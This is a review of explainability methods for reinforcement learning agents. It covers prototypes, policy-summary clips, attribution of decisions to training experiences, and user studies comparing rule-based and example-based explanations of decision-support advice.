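The last column is the harder test, because game agents often repeat an action for many frames and a surrogate can score well by repeating it too. On the same two Atari games, VIPER's trees reached a fidelity of only 45% and 31%, using features that the researchers had extracted from the screen. A VIPER tree can still play well despite often disagreeing with the network, because Bastani and colleagues designed the training to give little weight to states where the choice of action hardly matters.

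Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, put the prototypes into the agent itself. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, keeps the trained network as an encoder but replaces its last step. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation. The original network multiplies the encoded state by learned weights to get an action. PW-Net gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of the state's similarities to that action's prototypes:

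similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

Here d is again the distance, and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is very high for a near-exact match and falls to about 0.69 at a distance of 1 and about 0.11 at a distance of 3. People choose the prototypes and set the weights by hand.

The choice of prototypes affects how the car drives. If the car has one prototype for accelerating, at speed 40, and one for braking, at speed 60, with equal weights, it takes the action of the nearer one. It therefore switches at 50 and correctly brakes at 53. With prototypes at 48 and 60, it switches at 54 and accelerates at 53. The explanation "this is more like 48 than 60" would then be accurate, because the prototypes are now the policy, but the car would be breaking the speed limit. A state that seems typical to a person may also be a poor prototype. Speed 20 is a good example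 of slow driving, but paired with 60 it would make the car brake at 41.

### Choosing prototypes automatically

Picking prototypes by hand is slow, and for some agents hardly possible. In one standard task, a simulated humanoid has to stand up by controlling 17 continuous forces, and its state is a long list of numbers. Vamshi and Yang select the prototypes automatically:

1. Run the trained agent and record its encoded states and actions. If the actions are continuous, label each state with the control that the agent used most strongly.
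2. Train a small network that moves states with the same label closer together and states with different labels further apart. It also learns one reference point for each label.
3. During this training, preserve the local shape of the data. The method approximates the data with small flat patches, and similarity falls faster with distance away from a patch than with distance along it.
4. For each label, take the recorded state nearest to the reference point as the prototype. Then train a PW-Net with these prototypes fixed.

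The table gives average rewards for four of the six tasks. "Learned jointly" means the prototypes and the policy were trained at the same time, and "cluster centres" means the prototypes came from k-means, a standard clustering method.

| Task | Original network | PW-Net | Automatic | Learned jointly | Cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −10.2 | −1.6 |
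| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | 197.9 | −105.7 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 | −19.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | 131.0 | −423.4 |

Bad prototypes clearly ruin the agent's performance, while automatically chosen ones do not. The automatic method's advantage over PW-Net in Pong is less certain, because Vamshi and Yang reused the published PW-Net scores for Pong and Car Racing but measured the original networks again. They also report rewards without saying how often the wrapped agent takes the same action as the original network. A wrapped agent that scores 15.0 where the original scored 12.1 must be playing differently, so its prototypes explain its own behavior better than the original's.

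The main version of the method selects only one prototype per action. Whenever the racing car brakes, the driver sees the same picture of braking, whether the car is entering a bend or avoiding an obstacle. This gives an overview of the policy but does little to explain the particular decision. Adding prototypes raised the reward at first in both BipedalWalker and Pong, but the reward then levelled off in BipedalWalker and fell in Pong. Vamshi and Yang attribute the fall to noise from encoding pixels.

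The labels also lose information. For most continuous tasks, the method ignores the direction of a force, so one prototype may represent pushing a joint in either direction. A prototype selected by software may also be hard for a person to interpret, since only two of the six tasks, Car Racing and Pong, give the agent images. Even in Car Racing, participants rated prototypes chosen by people slightly higher than those chosen by software for every action except accelerating.

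### Similar to the network or to a person

People judge situations by how they look, which can be misleading. Two consecutive frames of Super Mario Bros. can look almost identical even though Mario is running in the first and starts to jump in the second. A hole and a pipe look very different, but Mario has to jump over both.

Ragodos and colleagues try to account for both kinds of similarity. They first train the encoder to place two states close together if they occur within a short time of each other and receive the same action, and further apart if they are far apart in time or receive different actions. They then add a layer that can shift the encodings slightly while ProtoX learns to predict the agent's actions. The 30 states most similar to a jump over a hole were other moments from jumps over a hole before this layer, but included jumps over a green pipe after it.

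A reader can learn from a match like that if they can see what the two situations have in common. Suppose the car's network also receives a rain sensor reading and has learned to ignore it. For a dry road at 53, the best match by the network's measure might be a wet road at 60. A passenger could easily conclude that the car brakes because of rain, since the case doesn't show that the retrieval correctly treated rain as irrelevant.

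Showing more cases makes such accidents easier to spot. To interpret a prototype from Seaquest, a submarine game, Ragodos and colleagues overlaid its 60 most similar states as faint images. The submarine appeared in several positions, but there were always enemies to its right, which suggested that it was firing at them. Some other prototypes remained puzzling because they showed the submarine firing with no enemy in view. The agent had learned to shoot at enemies before they entered the screen.

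A misleading similarity can also be mistaken for a finding about the agent. Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumped and always ran into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment before the collision with an open stretch at the start of the level. When they covered parts of the prototype, only covering the sky affected the similarity, so they concluded that the agent was looking only at the sky. But the similarity comes from ProtoX's encoder, which had no access to the agent's network. A model that imitates an agent that never jumps gains little by detecting enemies, whatever the agent itself responds to. The test shows which parts of the image ProtoX used, and testing whether the agent used them too would require altering the agent's own input.

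### Clips of the moments that matter most

Retrieval and prototypes both start from a decision that someone wants explained. A person who is about to rely on an agent may not have a particular decision in mind and may want to know how it behaves in general. For this, Amir and Amir developed HIGHLIGHTS, which makes a policy summary out of short clips. It uses state importance, the gap between the best and worst action values, and works while the agent plays:

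1. At each step, calculate the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add one for this state. If it is full, add the clip only if the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, and drop that one.
3. Make each clip 40 states long, with 29 states before the important one and 10 after it, so that viewers can see how the situation arose and what followed.
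4. After adding a clip, skip the next 50 states so that clips do not overlap.

Amir and Amir ran this algorithm over 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man. The fourth step can make it miss the most dangerous moment. As a ghost approaches, importance may rise for many steps, and the algorithm picks the first state that qualifies. If the most dangerous moment comes 20 steps later, the algorithm skips it and the clip ends before it. A version that works on finished recordings can rank all the states before choosing any. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to work offline in this way and applies it to deep networks.

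The most important states may all be alike, so Amir and Amir also made a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares a new state only with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Suppose the car's summary has room for two clips and contains one at speed 40, with an importance of 1, and one at speed 60, with an importance of 46. The car then reaches 62, where the importance is 50. HIGHLIGHTS drops the clip at 40, which leaves two clips of a speeding car braking. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces the clip at 60 instead, so the viewer sees the car accelerate at 40 as well as brake at 62.

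### The same quantity in clips and in rules

HIGHLIGHTS usually ranks states by the same number that VIPER uses as a sampling weight, but the two methods apply it differently. VIPER draws states in proportion to it, so 1,000 draws from the car's four records would include about 61 from the three lower speeds. Ordinary states also count for more in VIPER if they occur often, as the stopped car did in the earlier example. HIGHLIGHTS keeps only the few top-ranked states, so a state with an importance of 1 is no more likely to be selected if the car visits it a thousand times.

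For that reason, viewers can learn little from the clips about how often anything happens. A viewer who sees five narrow escapes cannot tell whether the agent has one in every game or one in every fifty games. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice of agent with a single event in a clip, and recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Even so, people identified the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents more often with these clips than with random ones.

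Selecting cases by importance also tends to leave out the ones that would reveal a rule. An agent with two actions switches between them where their values are equal, so the importance there is zero. If the values change gradually, the states just either side of the boundary are the least important. The car is an exception because the fine makes the value of accelerating drop suddenly at 50. Someone who wants to learn a threshold therefore needs different cases from someone who wants to see how the agent handles danger.

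Both methods also rely on the agent's own estimates. If the car has never been fined, it may assign nearly the same value to accelerating and braking at 60. HIGHLIGHTS would then leave out the speeding that a passenger most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognise important states and suggest combining the importance values of several agents.

### Ranking whole trajectories

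A clip of 40 states may be too short to show a plan. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank complete trajectories instead. They multiply the importance of each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then average the result over the trajectory. The measure that worked best divides the current state's value by the final state's value.

Including closeness to the goal made a large difference in LunarLander, where the trajectories were recorded throughout training and included many failures. The five trajectories with the highest average importance alone had a mean reward of 117, and all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. With closeness to the goal included, the top five had a mean reward of 207 and took 319 steps on average. Importance alone probably favours a lander that stays in difficulty. Similarly, a learner that drives at 60 throughout has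 an average importance of 46, while one that stays at 40 has an average of 1.

Clifford and colleagues then select the trajectory with the best outcome from those ranked highest and test it. At each state, they replace the agent's action with a different one and let the agent continue with its usual policy. In LunarLander, every such change to this trajectory reduced the reward, while some changes to the trajectory selected by importance alone increased it.

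This is a good use of cases because it explains the choice of one path over another by showing particular alternatives. But the procedure selects a successful trajectory, so it is bound to make the agent look good. The chosen run may also come from an earlier stage of training, when the agent followed a policy it has since abandoned. Clifford and colleagues found the ranking less informative for a fully trained agent, because nearly all its trajectories were equally good. They suggest looking instead for the few critical states within one trajectory, which is closer to what HIGHLIGHTS does.

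### A similar case need not be the cause

None of these selection methods shows how an agent learned its behavior, although an explanation like "It brakes because a similar car that reached 74 received a penalty" sounds like a claim about how the agent learned to brake. Amir and Amir made their clips after training ended, so the events in them cannot have shaped the policy. The library in Towers's method records how a trained agent behaves, and deleting the retrieved record would not change the agent's next action.

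In a PW-Net, the prototype is part of the calculation that produces the action, so moving it from 40 to 48 changes what the car does at 53. However, the encoder that makes the comparison learned from many other experiences. In ProtoX, replacing a prototype can change only the surrogate's prediction. The car may have learned to brake from a penalty on a drive missing from the log, at a speed unlike any recorded there.

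## Can a decision be traced to the training experiences that caused it?

A training experience caused a decision if the agent would have decided differently without it. To test this, a researcher has to remove the experience from the training data, retrain the agent and compare the two agents' actions in the same state. Finding a similar recorded state is much easier, but it does not show causation, since one policy can produce similar actions in both states without either causing the other.

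Removing experiences one at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the car from the earlier sections is at speed 60, where its estimated values were initially 7 for accelerating and 6 for braking. During training, it accelerated at that speed twice and was fined both times. Either fine alone would have lowered the value of accelerating below 6, so the car still brakes if a researcher removes one of these experiences, but accelerates if both are removed. Researchers therefore often look for a group of experiences whose removal changes the action.

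Some methods described as attribution do not test the effect of removing training data. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) divide recorded trajectories into behaviours, such as "moving left" and "filling oxygen" in Seaquest. They train a separate imitator on each behaviour and assign a new action to the behaviour whose imitator comes closest to reproducing it. They present this as insight into where the agent learned its decisions, but the agent learned from all the behaviours together, and the method never checks what it would do if trained without one of them. A match with "filling oxygen" therefore shows only that the action is typical of a submarine refilling its oxygen.

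### Retraining without a group of trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, do remove experiences. They study offline agents, which learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the action. But even 60 trajectories have about 10¹⁸ possible subsets, so the method removes whole clusters:

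1. Encode each trajectory as a list of numbers, using a neural network that reads its states, actions and rewards in order.
2. Cluster the trajectories with similar encodings.
3. Combine the encodings into a summary of the full data set, and make another summary of the data without each cluster. The distance between two summaries measures how much a removal changes the data.
4. Retrain the agent once without each cluster, keeping the algorithm, settings and starting weights the same.
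5. In the state of interest, find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several tie, attribute the decision to the cluster whose removal changes the data least.

In a small grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for falling into lava and loses 0.1 for any other move. To explain why it moves right from one cell, Deshmukh and colleagues show three trajectories, only one of which passes through that cell. A search for similar states would probably have missed the other two. However, the researchers tested the whole cluster by retraining, then picked these three trajectories from it by how well they matched the situation, so what the reader saw still depended on similarity.

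The method gave less clear results in Seaquest. In the grid world, removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of states. In Seaquest, removing any of the eight clusters changed about 90% or more of the actions. The game's actions are separate buttons, and the measure of difference treats any two of them as equally far apart. Nearly all the clusters therefore tie in most states, and the tie-break in step 5 determines which one receives the attribution. The cluster whose removal changed the data least received 31% of the attributions, the next one 26%, and none of the others more than 12%. Removing the same number of random trajectories would show how much of the change in behaviour is specific to a cluster.

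Deshmukh and colleagues also trained a Seaquest agent with a second algorithm and took the similar attributions as a sign of reliability. But the tie-break depends only on the data, which was the same for both agents. The two algorithms' published shares of changed actions also match to four decimal places, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, repeated the work in all three environments and had to rebuild the code for Seaquest and Half Cheetah. They also tried another way of clustering the trajectories and judged the method effective.

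### Agents with several objectives

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) use the same remove-and-retrain approach for agents that balance several objectives. Their version of Half Cheetah has to run fast and save energy, and the user sets the weight of each goal. For each setting of the weights, they record 25 episodes of the trained agent, cut them into pieces of 20 steps and cluster the pieces. They train one stand-in agent on all the pieces and each of the others with one cluster left out. They then compare the stand-ins' returns for speed and energy saving.

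When speed and energy saving had equal weight, leaving out a cluster of small, slow hops raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for energy saving by 15%. Leaving out a cluster of long, fast strides lowered the return for speed by 29% and raised the return for energy saving by 11%. When speed had three quarters of the weight, no removal changed either return by more than 5%.

These figures are total returns, so they do not explain any individual decision. They also describe the stand-in, which with equal weights had a speed return of 1,781, compared with 1,975 for the trained agent. The recordings were made after training. They can show which behaviours an imitator needs to see to balance speed and energy in the same way, but the original agent may have learned to hop from quite different experiences.

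### Agents that collect their own data

An agent that learns online gathers new data with each version of its policy, so if it had missed an early experience, it would have acted differently afterwards and recorded different states. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking at one round of training at a time in PPO, which alternates between recording a batch of experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that batch.

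Their method compares gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the network, how much a small increase in that weight would raise some quantity. One gradient is for the logarithm of the probability of the action to be explained, and the other is for PPO's training objective on a single record. The record's score is

influence = sum over the round's updates of ⟨∇ log π(a|s), ∇L(record)⟩

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, L is the training objective and the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". A positive score means that training on the record pushed the agent towards the action.

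Suppose a policy has only two weights, w and b, and scores braking as w × speed + b, with speed measured in tens. The gradient of this score at speed 60 is (6, 1). A record in which the car braked at speed 74 and did better than expected pushes the weights in the direction (7.4, 1). Ignoring factors that depend on the current probabilities, the record's influence on braking at 60 is 6 × 7.4 + 1 × 1 = 45.4. A similar record at speed 20 has an influence of 6 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 13, so it also makes braking at 60 more likely, even though driving at 20 is a very different situation.

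Hu and colleagues saw something similar in a driving simulation, where they traced how an agent learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had gone better than expected or another action had gone worse, largely regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records also tended to show the car close behind another vehicle. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise. So the experiences that first taught the agent to slow down did not have to resemble the situation in which it later did so.

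Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". A score estimates the direction in which a record pushed the policy during one round, so it may not predict what would have happened without the record. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing groups of records and retraining for two rounds, with the changed policy collecting new data for the second. They compared the predicted and actual effects on an estimate of return, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation for gradient similarity was 0.06 for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and 0.14 for Half Cheetah.

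Liu and colleagues' own method follows a record's effect through later updates as well. It scored 0.19 and 0.22, which is better but still weak. They also found records in LunarLander that seemed harmful over a short horizon but helped the agent in the long run. Both teams mainly use their scores to improve training by discarding harmful records. A rough score may be good enough for that, but it is a poor basis for telling someone that a particular experience caused a particular action.

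### Replaying a driving agent's mistakes

If an agent stores its action values in a table, researchers can calculate exactly the effect of removing an experience from its log. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds, the car observes seven features, including its speed, its position in the lane and the gap to the nearest object, and picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It learns by Q-learning in six stages, partly from a rule-based teacher's demonstrations. The last stage is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The car earns reward mainly for progress and loses 100 for leaving the road, or 1 for a minor hazard such as touching the edge of the lane.

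The log contains every update to the table, in order, with its state, action, reward, next state and step size. Replaying the whole log from the same starting table reproduces the trained table exactly. Irfan and colleagues call an update a bad experience if it involved a collision, a road departure or a minor hazard. They also replay the log without the bad experiences, and again with those experiences included but their penalties removed. In the second version, the car still leaves the road and the episode still ends, but the car loses no points for the mistake.

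The table shows how many of 40 new starting positions led to the goal. In each row, the researchers altered only the log of that stage.

| Stage | Everything kept | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

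The bad experiences made a large difference on the full task but almost none in three of the stages. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than skipping the experiences. Without the penalty, the agent still gets the reward for progress when it takes a dangerous action, so it may learn to prefer that action. On the full task, the agent trained without the penalties failed 40 times, each time by leaving the road.

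Skipping experiences can also mislead the agent, because an action it never learns about keeps its starting value. In a small cliff-walking task, stepping off the cliff had a value of −109 after normal training. When training skipped the falls, the value stayed at 0, and the agent kept walking off the cliff until time ran out.

Part of the drop from 33 to 0 may come from the amount of data altered. Bad experiences make up 75,614 (22%) of the 344,627 updates in the full task's log. Irfan and colleagues did not remove the same number of ordinary updates for comparison.

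### One turn and episode 435

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at starting points from which the original agent reached the goal but an altered agent failed. From the altered agent's last ten decisions, they took the latest one where the original agent would have acted differently. This gave 47 distinct decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that changed the original agent's choice when they skipped the group or removed its penalties. The search covered the state where the decision was made and the states that either action led to.

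It found such a group for all 47 decisions. In 46 cases, the agent switched to the action the failing agent had taken. The median group contained one experience.

In one of these decisions, the original agent steered left and braked, while the agent trained without bad experiences went straight with the throttle on and then left the road. A single update from training episode 435 explains the difference. In that episode, the car went straight with the throttle on in the same encoded state and left the road, and the update lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53. The margin in the next table is the value of steering left and braking minus the value of going straight with the throttle on.

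| Treatment of the episode-435 experience | Margin | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 | left and brake |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | left and brake |
| Skipped | −1.49 | straight and throttle |

"It turned because going straight took it off the road in episode 435" therefore passes the test, since the agent would go straight without that experience. "It turned because of the penalty" narrowly fails, because the agent still turns when only the penalty is removed. The penalty accounts for most of the total change, 5.66 out of 7.63. The other 1.97 comes from the step's ordinary reward and the end of the episode, after which the car could earn nothing more.

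The researchers ran two controls. First, they removed the same number of random bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, which never changed the decision. This is a weak test when the agent learns a table, because each update directly changes only one entry. Second, they removed ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the rejected action in the same state. This changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so a bad experience is sometimes only one of several causes.

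They also tested whether the explained decisions mattered for the drive. They let the failing agent drive up to the decision and then gave control to the original agent, which reached the goal in three of nine valid runs. With the explaining experiences removed from its training log, the original agent failed in all nine, in the same way as the failing agent. In the six runs where the unmodified original agent failed, it took control only one to four steps before the car left the road.

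These states lie on the failing agent's route, and the original agent never passed through most of them on its own successful drive. Some of the decisions also had little basis. In four of the 47, the two actions had exactly equal values and the agent took whichever came first in a fixed list. In five, it had never updated the value of the action it chose.

### What replay leaves out

Replay changes what the agent learns from a fixed log, but it cannot change the later experiences in that log. If the car had never left the road in episode 435, the agent might have explored other actions in episode 436, and the teacher might have stepped in at different moments. The agent might even have learned the same lesson from another accident. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so they showed which experience mattered in this log, but in another training run the agent might have relied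 on a different one.

The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that changes in later data may matter little at first. Their full method accounts for how removing a record changes the data the agent collects afterwards. Without this part, the correlation with real retraining fell only from 0.192 to 0.191 for Ant and did not fall for Half Cheetah. But they tested only two rounds, whereas the log of the car's full task covers 1,200 episodes.

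Exact replay also depends on the table. In a neural network, one update changes weights that the agent uses in many other states, as the record at speed 20 did in the two-weight policy. A large network's decision may depend on thousands of such small updates. Deleting any one of them would leave the action unchanged, just as deleting one of the two fines did, and a list of the top three experiences would leave out most of the cause.

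Removing whole clusters can capture more of this shared influence, but each cluster requires another training run, and the result is less specific. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation. It switches off a different part of the network for each experience, then uses this to estimate the effect of deleting that experience without retraining. These estimates still need to be checked against the effects of actually removing experiences. Irfan and colleagues suggest doing this with small tabular agents, for which the exact effects are known.

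### Tests with people

Deshmukh and colleagues asked ten people who already knew the grid world which trajectory best explained the agent's move. The choices included trajectories attributed by the method, a random one and one from another cluster. Participants picked an attributed trajectory 70% of the time. Guessing would have given 50% if half the choices were attributed, as they were in a second task. In that task, participants selected every trajectory they considered relevant. Nine of the ten selected one of the two attributed trajectories, but the other was selected no more often than a random one.

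This study measured whether people agreed with the method, which they could do by picking a trajectory that passes close to the agent. It did not test whether seeing the real causes helped people predict the agent's next move. Feng and colleagues expanded the study and found that the explanations were harder for people to interpret in more complex environments.

The papers on *D'BEAST*, *TREX* and the two gradient methods report no tests with people, nor does the paper by Rishav and colleagues. A developer could look up episode 435 and check why the car left the road, but nobody in these studies tried to use an explanation that way.

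## Do people understand advice better from rules or from examples?

The best-known experiments comparing rules with examples used advice from decision-support software, not reinforcement learning agents. The software recommends something, such as a dose of insulin, and a person decides whether to follow it. Each recommendation is independent of the others, whereas an agent's action changes the state it acts in next. The experiments therefore show what people learn from each format under simpler conditions than those of a driving or game-playing agent.

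### Two experiments on insulin advice

Van der Waa and colleagues asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine they had it and needed insulin before a meal. A fictitious system advised them to take a higher or lower dose than usual, based on six rules. It advised a lower dose if they planned to drink more than one unit of alcohol or exercise for more than 17 minutes, or if they had diarrhoea and nausea. It advised a higher dose if they had slept less than six hours, the temperature was above 26°C or their tension level was above 3. Water, caffeine and mood did not affect the advice.

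Participants first saw 18 situations, each with three of these nine factors and the system's advice. One group also received rules, another received examples, and the third received no explanation. Both kinds of explanation were contrastive, covering the system's advice and an alternative. In the researchers' illustration, the rule-based explanation gives one temperature below which the system advises a lower dose and another above which it advises a normal dose. The example-based explanation describes a day at 7°C when the lower dose was correct and a day at 31°C when the normal dose was. Participants then saw 30 new situations without advice, predicted the system's advice for each, and picked the factor that would decide it. Finally, they rated their own understanding.

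The second experiment tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow the advice. It had 45 new participants, and the system used the wrong threshold for three factors: 20 minutes of exercise instead of 17, 31°C instead of 26°C, and a tension level of 4 instead of 3. The system made mistakes when a value fell between the right and wrong thresholds, for example on a day at 28°C. In the first 18 situations, participants chose a dose and then learned whether they were right. The system's advice was correct in 12 of these. In the next 30, participants saw the advice, with an explanation if their group received one, and then chose a dose.

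Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below .05.

| Measure | All three groups | Rules vs none | Examples vs none | Rules vs examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | < .001 | < .001 | .796 | < .001 |
| Predicting new advice | .264 | – | – | – |
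| Self-rated understanding | .002 | .001 | .283 | .072 |
| Following the advice | < .001 | .049 | < .001 | .068 |
| Correct decisions | .192 | – | – | – |

Compared with no explanation, rules helped people name the deciding factor and made them feel they understood the system better. Examples had neither effect. Both formats made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly improved their predictions or decisions.

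### Why the rules did not help people predict

It is surprising that the rules did not improve prediction, because they stated the thresholds. Someone who has read that 17 minutes of exercise is the limit should know what the system will advise at 20 minutes. But participants had to remember six rules from 18 situations, or about three situations per rule if evenly spread. In discussions afterwards, most people who had received explanations said they were difficult to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both formats lacked the underlying cause. That is a plausible reason for the result, but the experiment did not test it because no group received a causal explanation.

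Many of the rules were also easy to guess. Participants who saw no explanation named the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Participants therefore had less to learn from the explanations than they would have with an unfamiliar system.

The null result for prediction leaves open whether one format was better. Van der Waa and colleagues report F = 14.816 beside p = .264, but that F is the figure for naming the factor and would give a p-value far below .001. With 15 people per group, a p-value of .264 corresponds to an F of about 1.4, which means that the explanation a person received accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in prediction scores. An experiment this small can easily miss an effect of that size.

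The way the examples were presented may also have made them less effective. Only people in the example group complained that the information was not concise or well arranged. Van der Waa and colleagues add that examples might have worked better with a longer learning phase, since people need time to infer a threshold from cases.

### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings of their own understanding had almost no relation to their measured understanding. The ratings had a correlation of −.007 with correct predictions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and a non-significant correlation of .192 with naming the right factor. In the second experiment, people's confidence that they could tell good advice from bad was similarly unrelated to how many correct decisions they made (.146).

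Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy were no better. The average estimate was 75.2% in the first experiment, where the system was always right but participants received no feedback. It was 74.8% in the second, where the system was right 66.7% of the time and participants had seen some of its mistakes.

If asked, these people would have said that the rules helped. The rules did help them name the factor behind the advice, but people who rated their understanding highly were no better at predicting the advice than people who rated it poorly.

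### Following advice that is wrong

Following advice more often is harmful only if the additional advice is wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues report how often people followed the system in total, without separating correct advice from incorrect advice, but the number of correct decisions provides a clue. If the system was right in 20 of the 30 test situations and wrong in 10, then

correct decisions = right advice followed + (10 − wrong advice followed)

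because there were only two doses to choose from, and rejecting wrong advice meant choosing the right one. Suppose an explanation leads someone to follow the advice four more times without changing their number of correct decisions. They must then have followed two more pieces of right advice and two more pieces of wrong advice. In the experiment, correct decisions rose slightly with both formats, and most with examples, so the split may have been a little better than even.

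There is stronger evidence that examples persuade people to follow advice than that rules do. The reported effect of rules (p = .049) depends on excluding one person in the rule group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion changed the outcome. They had expected examples to be more persuasive because examples show the system's past successes, but the difference between the two formats was not significant.

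*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Explanations with examples raised the first rate compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered. They lowered the second rate by 1.0 to 24.6 percent compared with no explanation. So the examples made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice. The study did not test rule-based explanations.

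### Eight kinds of explanation for everyday questions

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested more kinds of explanation on more people. They randomly assigned 286 people to eight conditions, about 36 in each. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people. For example, they had to pick the best season for a hike for someone who likes cool weather without insects or heavy rain and has allergies when flowers bloom. A virtual robot suggested an answer and explained it.

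Each case-based explanation gave three short earlier scenarios with their answers. Each decision tree had three true-or-false checks that led to the suggestion. The other conditions were a sentence about the most relevant feature, a counterfactual, a table of feature scores, a table of probabilities, a sentence about how many experts agreed, and no explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. In the main part of the study, the robot was wrong on five of 14 questions, and its explanations for those questions supported the wrong answers.

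Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", from 1 to 7, for a maximum total of 210. The average total was 172 for case-based explanations, 164 for decision trees and 158 for no explanation. The eight-point difference between cases and trees was not significant and amounts to about a quarter of a point per statement. Counterfactuals scored highest, at 177, and were the only explanations that people rated significantly above no explanation. The table of probabilities scored 145, significantly below every other kind of explanation.

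None of these differences carried over to behaviour. The conditions did not differ significantly in the number of correct answers, in trust, or in how often people accepted the robot's suggestions, whether right or wrong. People who rated the explanations higher answered slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of .15), but their ratings were much more closely related to trust (.56).

### Why the two studies differ on over-reliance

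Explanations made people follow the insulin advice more often but had no such effect on the everyday questions. One likely reason is that people could often answer the everyday questions themselves. Someone who knows that flowers bloom in spring can use that knowledge to reject the robot's answer. The exact temperature at which an insulin dose should change is harder to work out from common sense, so participants had less reason to overrule the system.

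The two experiments also presented the advice differently. Silva and colleagues told participants that a new robot was answering each question, so nobody could build up confidence in one robot. They also showed participants the correct answer and their running score every time, which regularly reminded them that robots make mistakes. In the insulin experiment, participants dealt with a single system and received feedback only during the first 18 situations.

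The everyday-question study may also have been unable to detect a modest effect. It had more people in each group but measured over-reliance with only five wrong suggestions. Participants also rated how much they agreed with each suggestion, and those who saw decision trees agreed more with wrong suggestions than those who saw feature scores or a sentence about the main feature. Average agreement with wrong suggestions was also positive for case-based explanations. Silva and colleagues put this result in an appendix because it comes from a single rating, and the people who agreed more did not accept significantly more wrong answers.

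The paper is inconsistent about whether explanations make people rely more on an agent. In its results, explanations did not change how often people accepted advice, but in its discussion of societal impact, the paper warns that several kinds of explanation may increase reliance on an agent even when it is wrong. The appendix supports that warning only for people's stated agreement.

### What makes an example convincing

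An earlier study, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, 2003), used a program that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants rated the predictions as significantly more convincing when they were explained with cases rather than rules. But the insulin experiments show that an explanation can persuade people without helping them make better decisions.

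*Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) used the same task to test how best to present a case. Its system predicted whether a drinker was over the limit by finding the most similar of 85 recorded pub visits. The 89 participants saw four kinds of explanation: the most similar case alone, and that case with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in sentences, or with a counterexample (the most similar drinker with the opposite result).

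People rated the counterexample lowest, although Gates and colleagues had expected it to help. On a five-point scale, it scored about 0.4 below the table for giving good information for assessing the decision, and about 0.3 below the single case for being convincing. Adding a comparison to the single case, in a table or in sentences, made no significant difference.

The counterexample may still be a good explanation despite its low ratings. It narrows down where the prediction changes, as the speeds 48 and 60 did for the car. It also gives the reader a reason to doubt the prediction, because a very similar drinker had the opposite result. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong, so doubt was often appropriate. But Gates and colleagues did not ask people to judge whether each prediction was right, so their study cannot show whether the counterexample confused people or made them sensibly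 cautious.

This affects how to interpret the insulin study, whose examples were also contrastive pairs. A single past success might have been more persuasive, but people would have learned even less about the threshold from it.

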